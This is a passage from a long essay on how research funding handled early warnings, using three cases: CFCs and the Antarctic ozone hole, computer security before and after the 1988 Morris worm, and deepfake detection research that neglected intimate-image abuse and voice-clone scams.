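The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second uses up an oxygen atom that might have formed another ozone molecule, and releases the chlorine to start again. Rowland and his collaborator Mario Molina at first calculated that the loss of ozone would be negligible. Then they realized that the chlorine survived each cycle, and that a single atom could destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

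If each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules, one kilogram of CFC-11, which has three chlorine atoms per molecule, could destroy about 100 tonnes of ozone. The ozone layer shrinks by much less than that because sunlight continually makes new ozone, but industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year.

The long lifetime of CFCs also meant that anyone who waited to see damage before acting would have to live with it for most of their life. If all emissions of CFC-11 stopped, the share left after *t* years would be roughly e^(−*t*/50), which is 82% after ten years and half after 35. If emissions continued at a steady rate, the gas would accumulate for decades, and Molina and Rowland expected concentrations to reach 10 to 30 times their 1974 level. This is an unusually severe form of Collingridge's dilemma, except that chemists could calculate the danger from reaction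 rates already measured in laboratories, without waiting for CFCs to spread.

### Who paid

The US Atomic Energy Commission paid for the calculation. It had supported Rowland's work on radioactive tracers since 1956, and in 1973 he added a study of CFC-11 to his yearly proposal. The Commission agreed, provided he paid for it from his existing funds for radioactivity research. Molina, who had just arrived as a postdoctoral researcher, chose the problem from several that Rowland offered him. Neither had much experience in atmospheric chemistry.

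Rowland had held a grant for 17 years and only needed permission to spend some of it differently, whereas Lovelock had to apply for new money and persuade a specialist committee that an unfamiliar idea deserved it. Rowland's funder also had no product to protect.

Rowland (1987) recalls that the 1974 paper in *Nature* attracted almost no attention at first. That September he and Molina took five copies of a 150-page report to a meeting of the American Chemical Society, which organized a press conference. The story spread across the country, and they gave out about 250 more copies within weeks. By late October the National Academy of Sciences had hastily assembled a panel of five, including Rowland, to judge how urgent the problem was.

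Other scientists were already studying the stratosphere over other concerns. Some had asked whether nitrogen oxides in the exhaust of supersonic airliners would destroy ozone, through a reaction cycle very similar to the chlorine one. After Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, the Department of Transportation ran the Climatic Impact Assessment Program to study how fleets of such aircraft would affect the upper atmosphere. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had found the chlorine cycle earlier in 1973 while studying volcanoes and exhaust from the planned space shuttle's rockets. In 1975 Congress told NASA to research and monitor the upper atmosphere, and by the end of 1978 the agency had two ozone instruments in orbit on its Nimbus 7 satellite.

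Industry also helped fund the research. CFC producers and users pointed out that nobody had found chlorine in the upper atmosphere, and they called for more research. Nineteen companies set up a Fluorocarbon Program Panel, which helped finance work on what happens to CFCs in the air. The Lawrence Hall of Science credits them for this, and the panel later helped pay for the Antarctic expeditions that helped show CFCs were destroying ozone. Asking for research can be a way to delay regulation, and it probably was here. But the companies were not the only funders, so they could not decide which questions went unstudied, as the lead industry had done.

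In 1975, two groups tested Molina and Rowland's 1974 calculations by sending empty, sealed containers up on balloons, opening them at altitude and bringing back samples of stratospheric air. The amount of CFC-11 fell with height almost exactly as predicted.

Policy moved more slowly, but the United States acted before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. Consumers began to avoid spray cans. Bills to ban CFCs in the cans failed in Congress, where the evidence seemed too weak. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences predicted that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually remove 6 to 7.5% of stratospheric ozone and increase the damaging ultraviolet light reaching the ground by 12 to 15%. Oregon banned CFC aerosols in 1977, and a federal ban took effect in 1978.

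### What the warning did to Rowland's standing

Rowland kept his post, but many of his colleagues avoided him. The New Statesman (2012) reports that hardly any university chemistry department invited him to speak for nearly a decade, and that industry groups did not invite him for twelve years. At a crucial point in the debate, he also announced results that weakened the case against CFCs without first checking them thoroughly. The article counts this among the reasons a ban took so long.

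Lovelock, whose measurements had started the inquiry, thought that Rowland and Molina were campaigning with "missionary" zeal and called for a "bit of British caution". Clarke and Dutreuil (2022) record in *Introduction* that he testified to a congressional committee on behalf of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, that the releases posed no imminent danger to ozone. When critics accused him of a conflict of interest, he answered that he had too many clients to depend on any one. He may well have been sincere, since he was developing his Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things keep conditions on Earth stable, and Aronowsky shows that he used it to cast doubt on the threat from CFCs.

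Molina and Rowland eventually won a share of the Tyler Prize for environmental work in 1983 and of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1995. Rowland could wait that long for recognition because he was already an established professor. A chemist looking for a first job in 1975 would have seen that few departments wanted to hear from Rowland.

### Twenty-eight years of readings at Halley

The ozone record at Halley, a British Antarctic Survey station on a floating ice shelf at the edge of the continent, goes back to the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. The original aim was to improve weather forecasting and test theories about atmospheric circulation, not to look for pollution. The station's Dobson spectrophotometer measures the amount of ozone overhead from the ratio of sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it barely absorbs.

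Observers wrote their readings on paper. Jonathan Shanklin, a physicist who joined the Survey in 1977, recalls in the National Library of Scotland's *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole* that converting one reading into an ozone value with log tables and a slide rule took about ten minutes. The station made up to a dozen readings a day, so one day's readings could take two hours to convert. The backlog that built up happened to cover the years when the ozone began to fall.

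Shanklin supervised the typing of the sheets and wrote programs to do the calculations. When the Survey planned an open day, he decided to show visitors that recent ozone values matched those of a decade earlier, so that people could stop worrying about spray cans and Concorde. But the springtime values were lower. One of his superiors thought this might be a one-off, and Shanklin kept working through the backlog.

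Meanwhile the Survey was looking for savings. In a HuffPost UK article, Bob Ward quotes Shanklin's recollection that in the early 1980s the Halley ozone measurements were "in the frame to be cut" because "nothing seemed to be changing". The measurements seemed unchanged partly because nobody had finished processing the data. Ward credits the Falklands war of 1982 with saving the Survey's budget, because it reminded the government that bases in the far south had strategic value.

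The decline was obvious once Shanklin had plotted the lowest springtime values for the whole period. The October average had been 300 to 320 Dobson units in the 1960s, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone about three millimetres thick at ground-level pressure. In 1984 it was below 200. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Shanklin published the finding in May 1985 and linked it to rising CFC concentrations.

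The better-funded theorists had not predicted such a large ozone loss over Antarctica. Their models gave a loss of a few per cent so far, and they expected the largest losses high above the tropics. They had left out the clouds that form over Antarctica when the winter stratosphere cools below −78°C. Reactions on the surface of those clouds turn chlorine from CFCs into an active form, which destroys ozone when the sun returns in spring. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this mechanism in 1986, and an aircraft expedition in 1987 produced decisive evidence that chlorine was the cause. The research of the 1970s had correctly identified chlorine from CFCs as a threat to ozone but badly underestimated how fast it could destroy it.

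Other Antarctic stations measured ozone only occasionally, too rarely to tell a bad year from a trend. Shanklin, writing for the United Nations, attributes the discovery largely to Halley's unbroken use of the same technique.

Monitoring brings researchers little credit. In an interview that a reader quotes on RealClimate, a blog about climate science, Farman complained of a "huge gulf" between the people who wrote papers and those who made the observations. A station's measurements usually change little from one year to the next, so they are hard to publish, and the monitoring is an easy target for cuts. By a theorist's standards, the Halley station had produced very little for a quarter of a century.

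### The satellite data that NASA supposedly threw away

RealClimate reviewed statements by members of the NASA team and found that a popular story about the ozone hole is only partly right. In that story, NASA's satellite recorded the hole for years while its software discarded the low readings as errors, and embarrassed scientists rechecked the data only after the British paper appeared.

The calibration did not extend below 180 Dobson units, so the software kept any lower value but attached a warning to it. Until 1983 nobody had recorded less than 200 units, so a limit of 180 was reasonable. In August 1984 the team began processing the measurements for October 1983 and noticed a surge of warnings. The most likely explanation was a broken sensor, so they compared the readings with the only Antarctic ground data they could get at short notice, which came from the South Pole. Those data showed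 a normal level of about 300 units. The South Pole group later discovered that it had read the wrong channels on its instrument, and withdrew the figures in 1986.

By December 1984 the NASA scientists trusted their data enough to submit a summary for a conference in Prague the following August. The British paper came out three months before the conference.

Farman remembered it differently, saying that the software had flagged about 70% of one October's readings and that "no-one was looking" at them. A summary submitted in 1984 shows that somebody did look, and it is stronger evidence than his memory. He had better grounds for his other complaint, that agencies will spend millions of dollars launching an instrument and then refuse to pay one person to study its data. The team did not start on the October 1983 data until ten months after the satellite had collected them.

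Poor communication did more harm than the software. Shanklin wrote to ask the American centre that handled satellite ozone data whether it could confirm his low values, but got no reply. The Halley figures were not public, so NASA could not check its readings against them. Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, presented low springtime values from the Syowa station at a conference in Greece in 1984. According to a blog commenter, people at the conference told him to check his calibration.

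*The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by UKRI, Britain's public research funder, cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the international treaty on CFCs would have come five to ten years later without the discovery. That looks too high if NASA was about to present the same hole in Prague. But the Halley record included a baseline from the 1950s and 1960s. The Nimbus 7 satellite, launched in 1978, could show that ozone was low in 1983, but not what had been normal before its launch. The British record probably saved months in spotting the hole, and perhaps longer in persuading people that it was new.

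### Was Montreal early or late?

In September 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which froze CFC production and called for a 50% cut by 1999. It has become the standard example of successful precaution, and there is a good case for that description. Governments had already adopted a framework convention on ozone in March 1985, two months before the Halley paper appeared, though it required no cuts. After the paper, some scientists still blamed the hole on rising air currents or the solar cycle, and the aircraft expedition that settled the matter took place the same year as the treaty. The treaty also prevented damage that was mostly still to come. UKRI cites a United Nations estimate that skin cancer cases worldwide would have been 14% higher by 2030 without it.

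The argument that action came late rests on the thirteen years after the 1974 warning. Rowland puts the northern hemisphere's CFC-11 concentration at about 70 parts per trillion in 1971, 170 in 1979 and 250 in 1987. Nearly a third of the 1987 total had therefore built up after the American aerosol ban, as manufacturers found new uses for CFCs in cleaning circuit boards and cooling cars. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) finds that if the world had acted straight after the warning, with substitutes and technology that were already available, the ozone hole would have been smaller and the ozone layer would have recovered sooner.

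The treaty's original terms were also too weak. Between 1979 and 1987, the concentration of CFC-11 rose by about 10 parts per trillion a year. CFC-11 has a lifetime of 50 years, so at a concentration of about 250 parts per trillion, natural breakdown was removing roughly 250/50, or 5, a year. Emissions must have been adding about 15. Halving them would have left 7.5, still more than was being removed, and the concentration would have kept rising towards 7.5 × 50, or 375. Just stopping the rise would have required a cut of two thirds. Governments tightened the treaty as evidence came in, and Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning* reports that in 1992 they brought forward the deadline for ending all production to 1996.

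The Montreal Protocol came in time to prevent ozone thinning that would have spread across the globe by the middle of this century, but too late to prevent the hole over Antarctica. Jones and Shanklin (1995), in *Continued decline of total ozone over Halley, Antarctica, since 1985*, found that the springtime loss was still growing ten years after its discovery. Immediate worldwide action in 1974 was unlikely, since the prediction that CFCs would deplete ozone was untested until the balloon flights of 1975. Rowland told Times Higher Education that in December 1973 he would have thought an international agreement within 13 years "not very likely". The American aerosol ban is a fairer comparison for Montreal, since other countries could have copied it in the late 1970s on the same evidence.

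Governments acted partly because they could see the damage clearly, but there were other reasons. Shanklin points out that manufacturers could supply substitutes, that nobody had to change how they lived, and that the word "cancer" made ozone a public health issue. Politicians could also understand a picture of a hole at a glance.

### Monitoring since the treaty

CFCs last so long that UKRI does not expect the atmosphere to recover fully until after 2070, and monitoring has to continue until then to show whether the treaty is working. Scientists have already detected one breach this way, when they noticed that CFCs were declining more slowly than they should and traced the excess to illegal production in China. The Chinese government then took action.

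Ozone monitoring in Antarctica remained insecure even after it revealed the hole. By 2012 the research council that funds the British Antarctic Survey had frozen the Survey's budget at £42 million and was consulting on merging it with an oceanographic centre in Southampton, according to HuffPost UK. Later the Survey had to leave Halley without staff in winter, so nobody was there to operate the Dobson instrument, and the ozone record went two years without data. BBC News' *UK Antarctic base restores ozone monitoring* reports that the Survey then automated the instrument and measurements resumed.

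## Computer security before and after the Morris worm

Unlike the harms of leaded petrol, the risks of insecure computers concerned a wealthy institution from the start. The US military began paying for research on computer security in the 1960s because it kept secrets on machines that several people shared. Its experts had described the main weaknesses by 1974, fourteen years before the Morris worm, a program written by a student, spread across the internet overnight. But the military classified much of this work or tailored it to its own needs, and few funders paid for research on protecting computers used by companies, universities and households.

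### Warnings from the Pentagon's own experts

The armed forces could protect an early computer by locking the room. That stopped working once many people could use the same machine at the same time from distant terminals. In 1967 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), set up a task force on the problem under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. The resulting Defense Science Board report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), concluded that existing technology could protect a shared computer if every user had a security clearance and every terminal and line was physically secure. It also found that nobody could yet secure an "open" system, which had uncleared users on unprotected lines. The internet later became an open system.

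Ware's group wanted ARPA and other agencies to study how to build and certify secure machines, and it wanted designers to include security controls from the beginning. It expected the problem to spread beyond the Defense Department and recommended circulating its findings to industry. Officials classified the group's Defense Science Board report as Confidential because they thought readers would take it for official policy, although, according to a note on its cover, it contained nothing that a well-stocked technical library lacked. DARPA declassified it in October 1975. In his foreword to the 1979 reissue, Ware wrote that civil agencies and industry had generally had no access to the report. The reissue left out the memorandum listing the research programmes the group wanted, but kept a section on research needs.

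Ware (1970) gave a separate warning about civilian records in *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*. He pointed out that a company running a data bank has to make a profit, and may neither know nor care what its clients do with the personal information in it. No trade body existed to police such companies. He wanted safeguards in place before data banks became common.

In 1972 the Air Force commissioned a research plan from a panel of ten specialists, and the consultant James Anderson wrote up their conclusions. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) blamed the assumptions of commercial designers, who had prepared for accidents but dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic for businesses, which were most of their customers. The panel found almost no work under way that would help the Air Force, and judged that Ware's report had not had its intended impact.

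The panel also thought it futile to patch known flaws in a system that nobody had designed to be secure. It estimated that a competent person could find and use a flaw in almost any system of the day within a month, for less than $3,000. If the owner repaired every known flaw, the attacker would need about three months and $8,000. One user and manufacturer had just repaired a large system this way, with more than 250 changes and 10 to 15 person-years of work. At the panel's rate of $2,000 a month, that is $240,000 to $360,000 of labour. On these figures, the repairs cost roughly fifty to seventy times as much as they added to the attacker's costs.

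The Air Force had a strong financial reason to try the panel's research plan, whose four parts would have cost about $29.6 million over six years. The Air Force was spending some $347 million a year on data processing, and the panel guessed that makeshift security, such as separate computers for secret and unclassified work, raised the cost of an average system by 40%. At that rate, the same work would have cost about $248 million a year on secure shared machines (347 ÷ 1.4), so the waste was about $99 million a year. The panel's range ran from 10% to over 100%, but even at 10% the waste would have been about $32 million a year, more than the cost of the whole six-year plan. The plan would not have saved all of that, since somebody would still have had to buy the new machines.

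### The best commercial system fails a test

Multics, a large shared system that MIT had helped develop and Honeywell sold, was the most secure operating system on the market. The Air Force proposed a research project to make it more secure, but Honeywell declined because it considered Multics secure enough. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, then set out to prove otherwise. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints their 1974 evaluation with a commentary.

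Karger and Schell broke into Multics repeatedly, using the kind of computer time that MIT and Honeywell sold to anyone. They also hid a back door, disabled so that it could do no harm, in the development copy of the system at MIT, and Honeywell unwittingly delivered it to the Pentagon. They hinted at it in their evaluation, but about a year passed before an audit at a General Motors site found it. They concluded that Multics was much better than its rivals and safe enough for users who all held high clearances, but that nobody should open it to the public without rebuilding its core. They expected professional attackers, first spies and later commercial criminals, to spread hostile software.

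Honeywell changed its mind about the improvements and shipped them to every customer as standard. The Air Force and MIT also began rebuilding the core. In August 1976 Air Force Systems Command ordered a stop to the Air Force's computer security work, including that project. Karger and Schell say that the work was going well, cost little by military standards and had support among users in all three services. The programme was their own, so another account might be less generous. However, a later system for Digital's VAX computers showed that the approach was technically possible.

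The computer industry also failed to use defenses it already had. A common flaw, the buffer overflow, occurs when a program receives more data than it has set aside room for and the excess overwrites other parts of its memory. Multics made this rare because its programming language truncated data that was too long and its hardware prevented data from being run as instructions. Designers of smaller computers borrowed many ideas from Multics but decided that security mattered less on machines with few users. The Morris worm later used a buffer overflow to enter many of the computers it infected.

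### Cohen's viruses

On 3 November 1983, the graduate student Fred Cohen thought of a program that copies itself into other programs, and his adviser, Len Adleman, suggested calling it a virus. *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes how he wrote one in eight hours and got permission to test it on a shared university computer. He made every infection by hand, built in tracing and did no damage. In each of five trials, the virus gained complete control of the machine within an hour, once in under five minutes. It infected even users who knew about the test.

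The administrators responded by banning all further security experiments on that computer, including some meant to improve its defences. Cohen then spent several months negotiating for tests on other systems. He offered to let the staff supervise everything, but they refused, and by his account the security officer would not read the proposals. The administrators would not even give him activity logs with the private details removed. Their concern may have been fair, since the machines held other people's work. The experiments needed hardly any money, so the main obstacle was getting permission.

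Despite the refusals, Cohen got two weeks in July 1984 on a Univac computer that followed the Bell-LaPadula rules, the standard formal model of military secrecy. These rules stop people from reading files above their clearance and stop secret information from flowing down to people without clearance. But they let a user with a high clearance run a program written by someone with a low clearance, so Cohen's virus could spread to higher levels without breaking any rule. Military research had concentrated on who could read data, whereas a virus alters it. Internet users also told the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, that the Defense Department cared more about restricting access to data than about keeping data intact (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, *Computer Security*, 1989).

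Cohen's difficulty in getting money is less well documented than the refusal of his experiments, which he wrote about within months. Lemos (2003), in *Decades after creation, viruses defy cure*, reports that around 1987 Cohen asked the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of university computer science, to support work on countermeasures. Cohen recalled that "they said it wasn't of current interest". The only source is his own account sixteen years later, and an agency can have several reasons for rejecting a proposal. He did publish his results in *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), which presented his experiments and a theoretical argument that complete protection was infeasible for large classes of systems.

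Others were worried by then. In his March 1988 column *Computer Viruses* (Denning, 1988), the computer scientist Peter Denning described a world of unprotected, networked machines and recommended "digital hygiene", mainly refusing software from untrusted sources. That advice would not have stopped the Morris worm, which spread without anyone accepting it.

### The night of 2 November 1988

In 1988 the internet connected about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, laboratories and government sites. On the evening of 2 November, Robert Morris Jr., a Cornell graduate student whose father worked for the National Security Agency, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It used flaws in two common utility programs, guessed weak passwords, and exploited settings that let computers on the same local network accept logins from each other without a password. A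 program that spreads itself this way is called a worm, though many reports called this one a virus.

The first sites noticed the worm at 9 p.m. Eastern time, and by early morning it had reached most of the country's major research centres. It kept copying itself, which slowed the machines so badly that staff disconnected them, but it destroyed no files and stole nothing. University programmers analysed it and published repairs, while government staff played only a small part. Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening.

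The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is poorly supported. According to Hoy and colleagues, someone at MIT estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the machines there, and others applied that percentage to the whole internet. But the worm could infect only two makes of computer, both running a particular family of software, and the proportion of these machines varied from site to site. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total between 1,000 and 3,000. He also estimated the damage at between $100,000 and $10 million. Two government laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500, so the low end must be wrong if their figures are correct.

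Much of the trouble came from weaknesses that administrators and manufacturers knew about. In October 1988 the University of California, Berkeley, distributed a repair for a flaw in a file-transfer program, but intruders still used the flaw against several sites in November and December. The manufacturer of some machines at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had not yet supplied a repair, and staff at the research company Mitre had missed one computer. Officials at one large manufacturer said they might have to prepare about twelve versions of a single repair, and that sending it to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars.

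### Response before prevention

DARPA created the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) in mid-November, about two weeks after the worm. It consisted of a five-person centre at Carnegie Mellon University and more than a hundred specialists the centre could call on. CERT coordinated responses to emergencies and passed on information about flaws and repairs, but could not order anyone to do anything. The Department of Energy started its own centre the following February.

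Research changed more slowly. In the spring of 1989, none of the three federal agencies that sponsored most security work had a project aimed specifically at viruses. They did fund a good deal of general research, including work on encryption and better ways of identifying users, which make many kinds of intrusion harder. Starting a research programme also takes longer than hiring five people. But the gap persisted, and in its 1991 report *Computers at Risk*, the National Research Council, which advises the US government, called for more long-term research and recommended a new organization to promote security in commercial systems.

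Fourteen years later another committee of professors and executives, the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC), described the same shortage. Its report *Cyber Security* (2005) blamed the country's insecurity on a "decades-long failure" to develop protective methods and train enough experts. It found that federal money had been moving from long-term research to short-term projects, and from civilian work to military and intelligence work, whose results were often secret. American universities had fewer than 250 active cybersecurity specialists, many without formal training in the field. Because funding was small and unstable, universities struggled to attract and keep these researchers.

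Researchers proposed more promising work on computer security than the NSF could fund. In July 2004 the agency had more than 150 proposals in its computer security competition. According to Route Fifty's *Cybsecurity research underfunded, executives say* (2004), an NSF official considered about a third of them scientifically promising, but the agency had money for only a tenth. On those numbers, it would reject some 35 promising projects. Route Fifty's *More funding needed for security R&D, IT committee says* (2004) puts that year's success rate for proposals to Cyber Trust, the NSF's $30 million security programme, at 8%.

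PITAC asked for at least another $90 million a year, which would have quadrupled the programme. If the applicants and grant size had stayed the same, the success rate would have risen from 8% to 32%, close to the share the official thought promising. The request therefore looks reasonable, although more money would also have attracted more applicants, and some committee members worked in the field that stood to gain. The timing was poor because Congress had just cut the NSF's total budget by more than $60 million (Nextgov, *Advisory panel recommends more federal R&D spending*, 2005).

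By then insecure computers were already causing serious damage. PITAC put the damage from recent worms in the billions of dollars, and CERT published 3,780 new flaws in 2004, more than twenty times as many as in 1995. The 1988 worm had shown the danger and led to an emergency service within two weeks, but sixteen years later civilian researchers were still competing for $30 million.

### Who pays for insecurity

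In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that systems stay insecure mainly because the people who could protect them do not bear the loss when protection fails. One of his examples is cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund it or show that the customer was wrong. British banks could more easily leave the loss with the customer. This apparent advantage made them careless, and they suffered more fraud.

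The same applies to a home computer that criminals use to attack someone else. Its owner might pay to protect their own files but has little reason to pay for a stranger's safety. The manufacturer also loses little from the attack, and buyers won't pay extra for a secure product because they cannot tell it from an insecure one. In 2002, Karger and Schell heard from manufacturers that the market would not pay for high security, and from customers that no mainstream manufacturer had offered it. PITAC adds that the benefit of a good security product is hard to record in a company's accounts because it is an attack that does not happen.

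Ross Anderson also showed why testing cannot make up for poor design. Suppose a large program contains a million flaws, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who works for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. A defender who spends ten million hours finds about 10,000, or 1%, so there is only a 1% chance that the defender has found the flaw the attacker will use. The numbers are only illustrative, since real flaws vary and many are much easier to find, but they support what James Anderson's panel had said about patching in 1972.

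Manufacturers may still have been right not to wait. Software gains value as more people use it, so a firm that ships early can win the whole market and repair its product afterwards. Ross Anderson accepted that this was rational for the firm, and it may have been good for customers too. Suppose a product is worth $100 million a year to its users, and making it secure would delay it by two years. Shipping at once gains them $200 million. If the insecure version then causes $10 million of damage a year for ten years, they are still $100 million better off. By the same reasoning, the early internet was probably worth having before it was secure. The worm cost at most $10 million on the Harvard estimate, while federal agencies alone were spending about $50 million a year on the network and universities had invested hundreds of millions.

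This argument supports shipping early, but it is a poor reason to neglect research. The NSF could have funded more work on secure design in the 1980s without delaying any products, and better methods would have shortened the delay that made security so expensive. In the example above, cutting the delay from two years to six months reduces the gain from shipping early to $50 million, which is less than the $100 million of damage. The manufacturer also receives the gains from an early release, while the losses may fall on a hospital or a bank customer years later, when the system has become difficult to replace. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, except that Ware and others had explained the danger before most of the systems existed.

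### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

Public funding for the basic tools of security remained precarious. Defenders around the world identify software flaws by their numbers in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which Mitre runs with US government money. The list grew by about 40,000 entries in 2024. In April 2025 Mitre warned that its contract would expire the next day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the government's civilian cyber defence body, extended the contract at the last moment for eleven months. The same year, the White House proposed cutting the NSF's whole budget by more than half for 2026. Congress rejected most of that cut in January 2026.

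## Deepfakes and research aimed at the wrong harm

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with artificial intelligence, usually to show a real person doing or saying something they never did. Civilian computer security was short of money for decades, but research on detecting faked media had a generous funder before the word "deepfake" existed. Researchers still largely neglected the people whom deepfakes hurt first. They concentrated on faked videos of well-known people, while most of the recorded damage came from faked sexual images of private people and from scams using cloned voices.

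### A defence programme older than the word

Computer scientists could alter a filmed face long before 2017. In 1997 a system called Video Rewrite changed footage of a speaker so that the lips matched a different soundtrack, which was useful for dubbing films. In 2016 Face2Face transferred one person's expressions to another person's face in real time.

By then the US military was already funding countermeasures. DARPA issued its call for proposals, *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), on 29 September 2015, about two years before the first deepfakes. The call said the playing field "currently favors the image manipulator" and asked for software that could automatically judge whether an image or video was authentic.

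DARPA's *Tactical Technology*, a budget document from May 2017, lists $17.0 million for MediFor in the 2016 fiscal year, with $22.5 million planned for 2017 and $28.9 million for 2018. The total of $68.4 million is probably the source of the $68 million that Futurism reported as two years' spending. The February 2018 edition cut the 2017 figure to $19.1 million, so the three-year total was closer to $65 million. In that edition, DARPA also requested $23.0 million for 2019. MediFor had nearly as many dollars in 2018 as the National Science Foundation's whole Cyber Trust programme had in 2004, though inflation had made each dollar worth less.

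DARPA also adapted quickly. The 2017 document discusses ordinary editing, which can leave clues such as inconsistent shadows. By February 2018, the plans covered media made with generative adversarial techniques, in which one neural network produces fakes and another tries to spot them, so both improve.

But MediFor's stated purpose was to establish whether media could be trusted "for military and intelligence purposes", and DARPA's *Media Forensics* identifies the misuse as propaganda and misinformation. According to GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*, the agency modelled how "high-profile individuals" such as the President move their heads and facial muscles, so that software could recognize an impostor. DARPA's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2019) announced a successor programme to defend against "large-scale, automated disinformation attacks". Military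 & Aerospace Electronics lists three SemaFor contracts worth a total of $34.8 million. By March 2024, the two programmes had produced hundreds of detection methods and analytic tools, according to DARPA (2024).

This research anticipated harm, and it came remarkably early in the technology's development compared with research on leaded petrol. But an agency that pays for research years in advance will usually choose the harms that concern its own mission, as the military did in its early work on computer secrecy.

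That mission did not cover the first known victims. In late 2017 a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" posted videos that put famous women's faces onto the bodies of pornographic performers. News coverage that December made it clear that people were using the technology to humiliate women sexually. The victims were celebrities because the software needed many pictures of a face, but it was reasonable to expect that later software would need fewer.

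### Raza's count of 438 papers

In *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), Shaina Raza of the Vector Institute in Toronto measured what the field had studied since then. Raza ran 40 searches in a large database of scholarly publications and got 13,159 records. Removing papers that lacked deepfake vocabulary, had too few citations or dated from 2026 left 3,124. Keeping only papers from major journals and conferences, plus preprints with at least five citations, left 438 from 2017 to 2025.

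A program then sorted the papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts. Each keyword had a weight from one to four, and a paper went into the category with the highest total. When two categories tied, the program chose the one with fewer papers, so ties counted against Raza's argument. Forty-nine papers, including surveys and watermarking research, addressed no particular threat. The other 389 are broken down below, alongside the 13 most widely cited benchmarks, which are shared datasets that researchers use to compare their detectors.

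| Threat | Papers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap and talking-head video, labelled "public figure" | 276 | 10 |
| Cloned voices and other faked audio | 111 | 3 |
| Sexual images of private people, made by peers | 1 | 0 |
| Fakes spread through private messaging | 1 | 0 |
| Fakes in live calls or streams | 0 | 0 |

The first category was the largest in every year. Nearly all of the audio papers test recorded speech offline, which limits their use against phone scams. A person who picks up the phone and hears what sounds like a relative asking for money needs a warning within seconds, based on compressed and patchy audio.

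The label "public figure" is somewhat misleading. Three of the ten benchmarks in that category contain videos of actors, and others contain miscellaneous faces from the internet. They all show visible faces with plenty of footage for comparison. It would be more accurate to say that 276 papers covered faked celebrity-type faces than that they covered politicians.

Since the category is so broad, a detector developed for it might also work on a faked nude picture of a schoolgirl, but the published case for relying on such transfer is weak. Some researchers defend the field's priorities by saying that whoever can detect the best fakes will catch the crude ones too. Raza searched the 438 papers for any that trained a detector on one of the face benchmarks and then tested it on intimate images, live phone audio or material from messaging apps, and found none. Even papers that only moved a detector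 from one face benchmark to another consistently reported large losses of accuracy. Companies may have run better tests in private.

The count is also less reliable because nobody checked the program's sorting against a hand-labelled sample. Raza calculates that even if every uncertain classification had wrongly favoured the "public figure" category, it would still be the largest, though its share would fall from 71% to roughly half. Mistakes matter more for the tiny categories, where Raza accepts that the difference between no papers and one or two means nothing.

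Coverage is a more serious problem. Research on victims and platforms often appears at conferences on computer security or human-computer interaction, but the sample has few papers from these venues. The appendix's list of accepted venues omits CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. "Child sexual abuse" was not among the phrases that qualified a paper for inclusion, so a study of AI-made abuse imagery that never used a word like "deepfake" would have been excluded at the first step. The citation threshold also removes work on unpopular subjects, which tends to get few citations.

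The count therefore supports the claim that machine-learning researchers who build detectors almost never made peer-made intimate images the subject of a prominent paper, but not that only one paper on them appeared worldwide in nine years. Anyone measuring the field's total budget or output would have missed this neglect, because deepfake detection as a whole looked busy and well funded.

### The harms that grew

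The best regularly updated statistics on AI-made sexual imagery come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports that analysts assessed 3,443 AI-made videos as criminal in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. About 65% of the AI-made videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

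That 260-fold rise in videos is real, but the total number of AI images and videos grew far less. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 8,029, only 14% more than the year before. The 2024 total must therefore have been about 7,000, nearly all of them still images. Subtracting the videos from the 2025 total shows that still images fell to about 4,600 that year. Offenders seem to have moved to video as soon as the tools allowed it. Still images then rose again. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), a bdnews24.com report, says that the IWF assessed 6,310 in six months, 40% more than in all of 2025. These figures also depend on where analysts look, and they miss most of what people send through encrypted apps.

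Raza uses the IWF's figures as evidence about images that peers make, but many of the people producing this material are adult offenders who have never met the child. Data from Report Remove, a helpline where British children can report sexual images of themselves, relates more closely to peer-made images. ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery* counts 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. But these reports include blackmail by strangers as well as cruelty by classmates.

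South Korea is the clearest case of the latter. In August 2024 it emerged that pupils had been making sexual deepfakes of girls and teachers they knew and sharing them in group chats on apps such as Telegram. Raza reports that the scandal involved more than 500 schools and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. She puts the number of victims in the thousands, but a news story in her bibliography says the education ministry had counted 799 students and 31 teachers by October.

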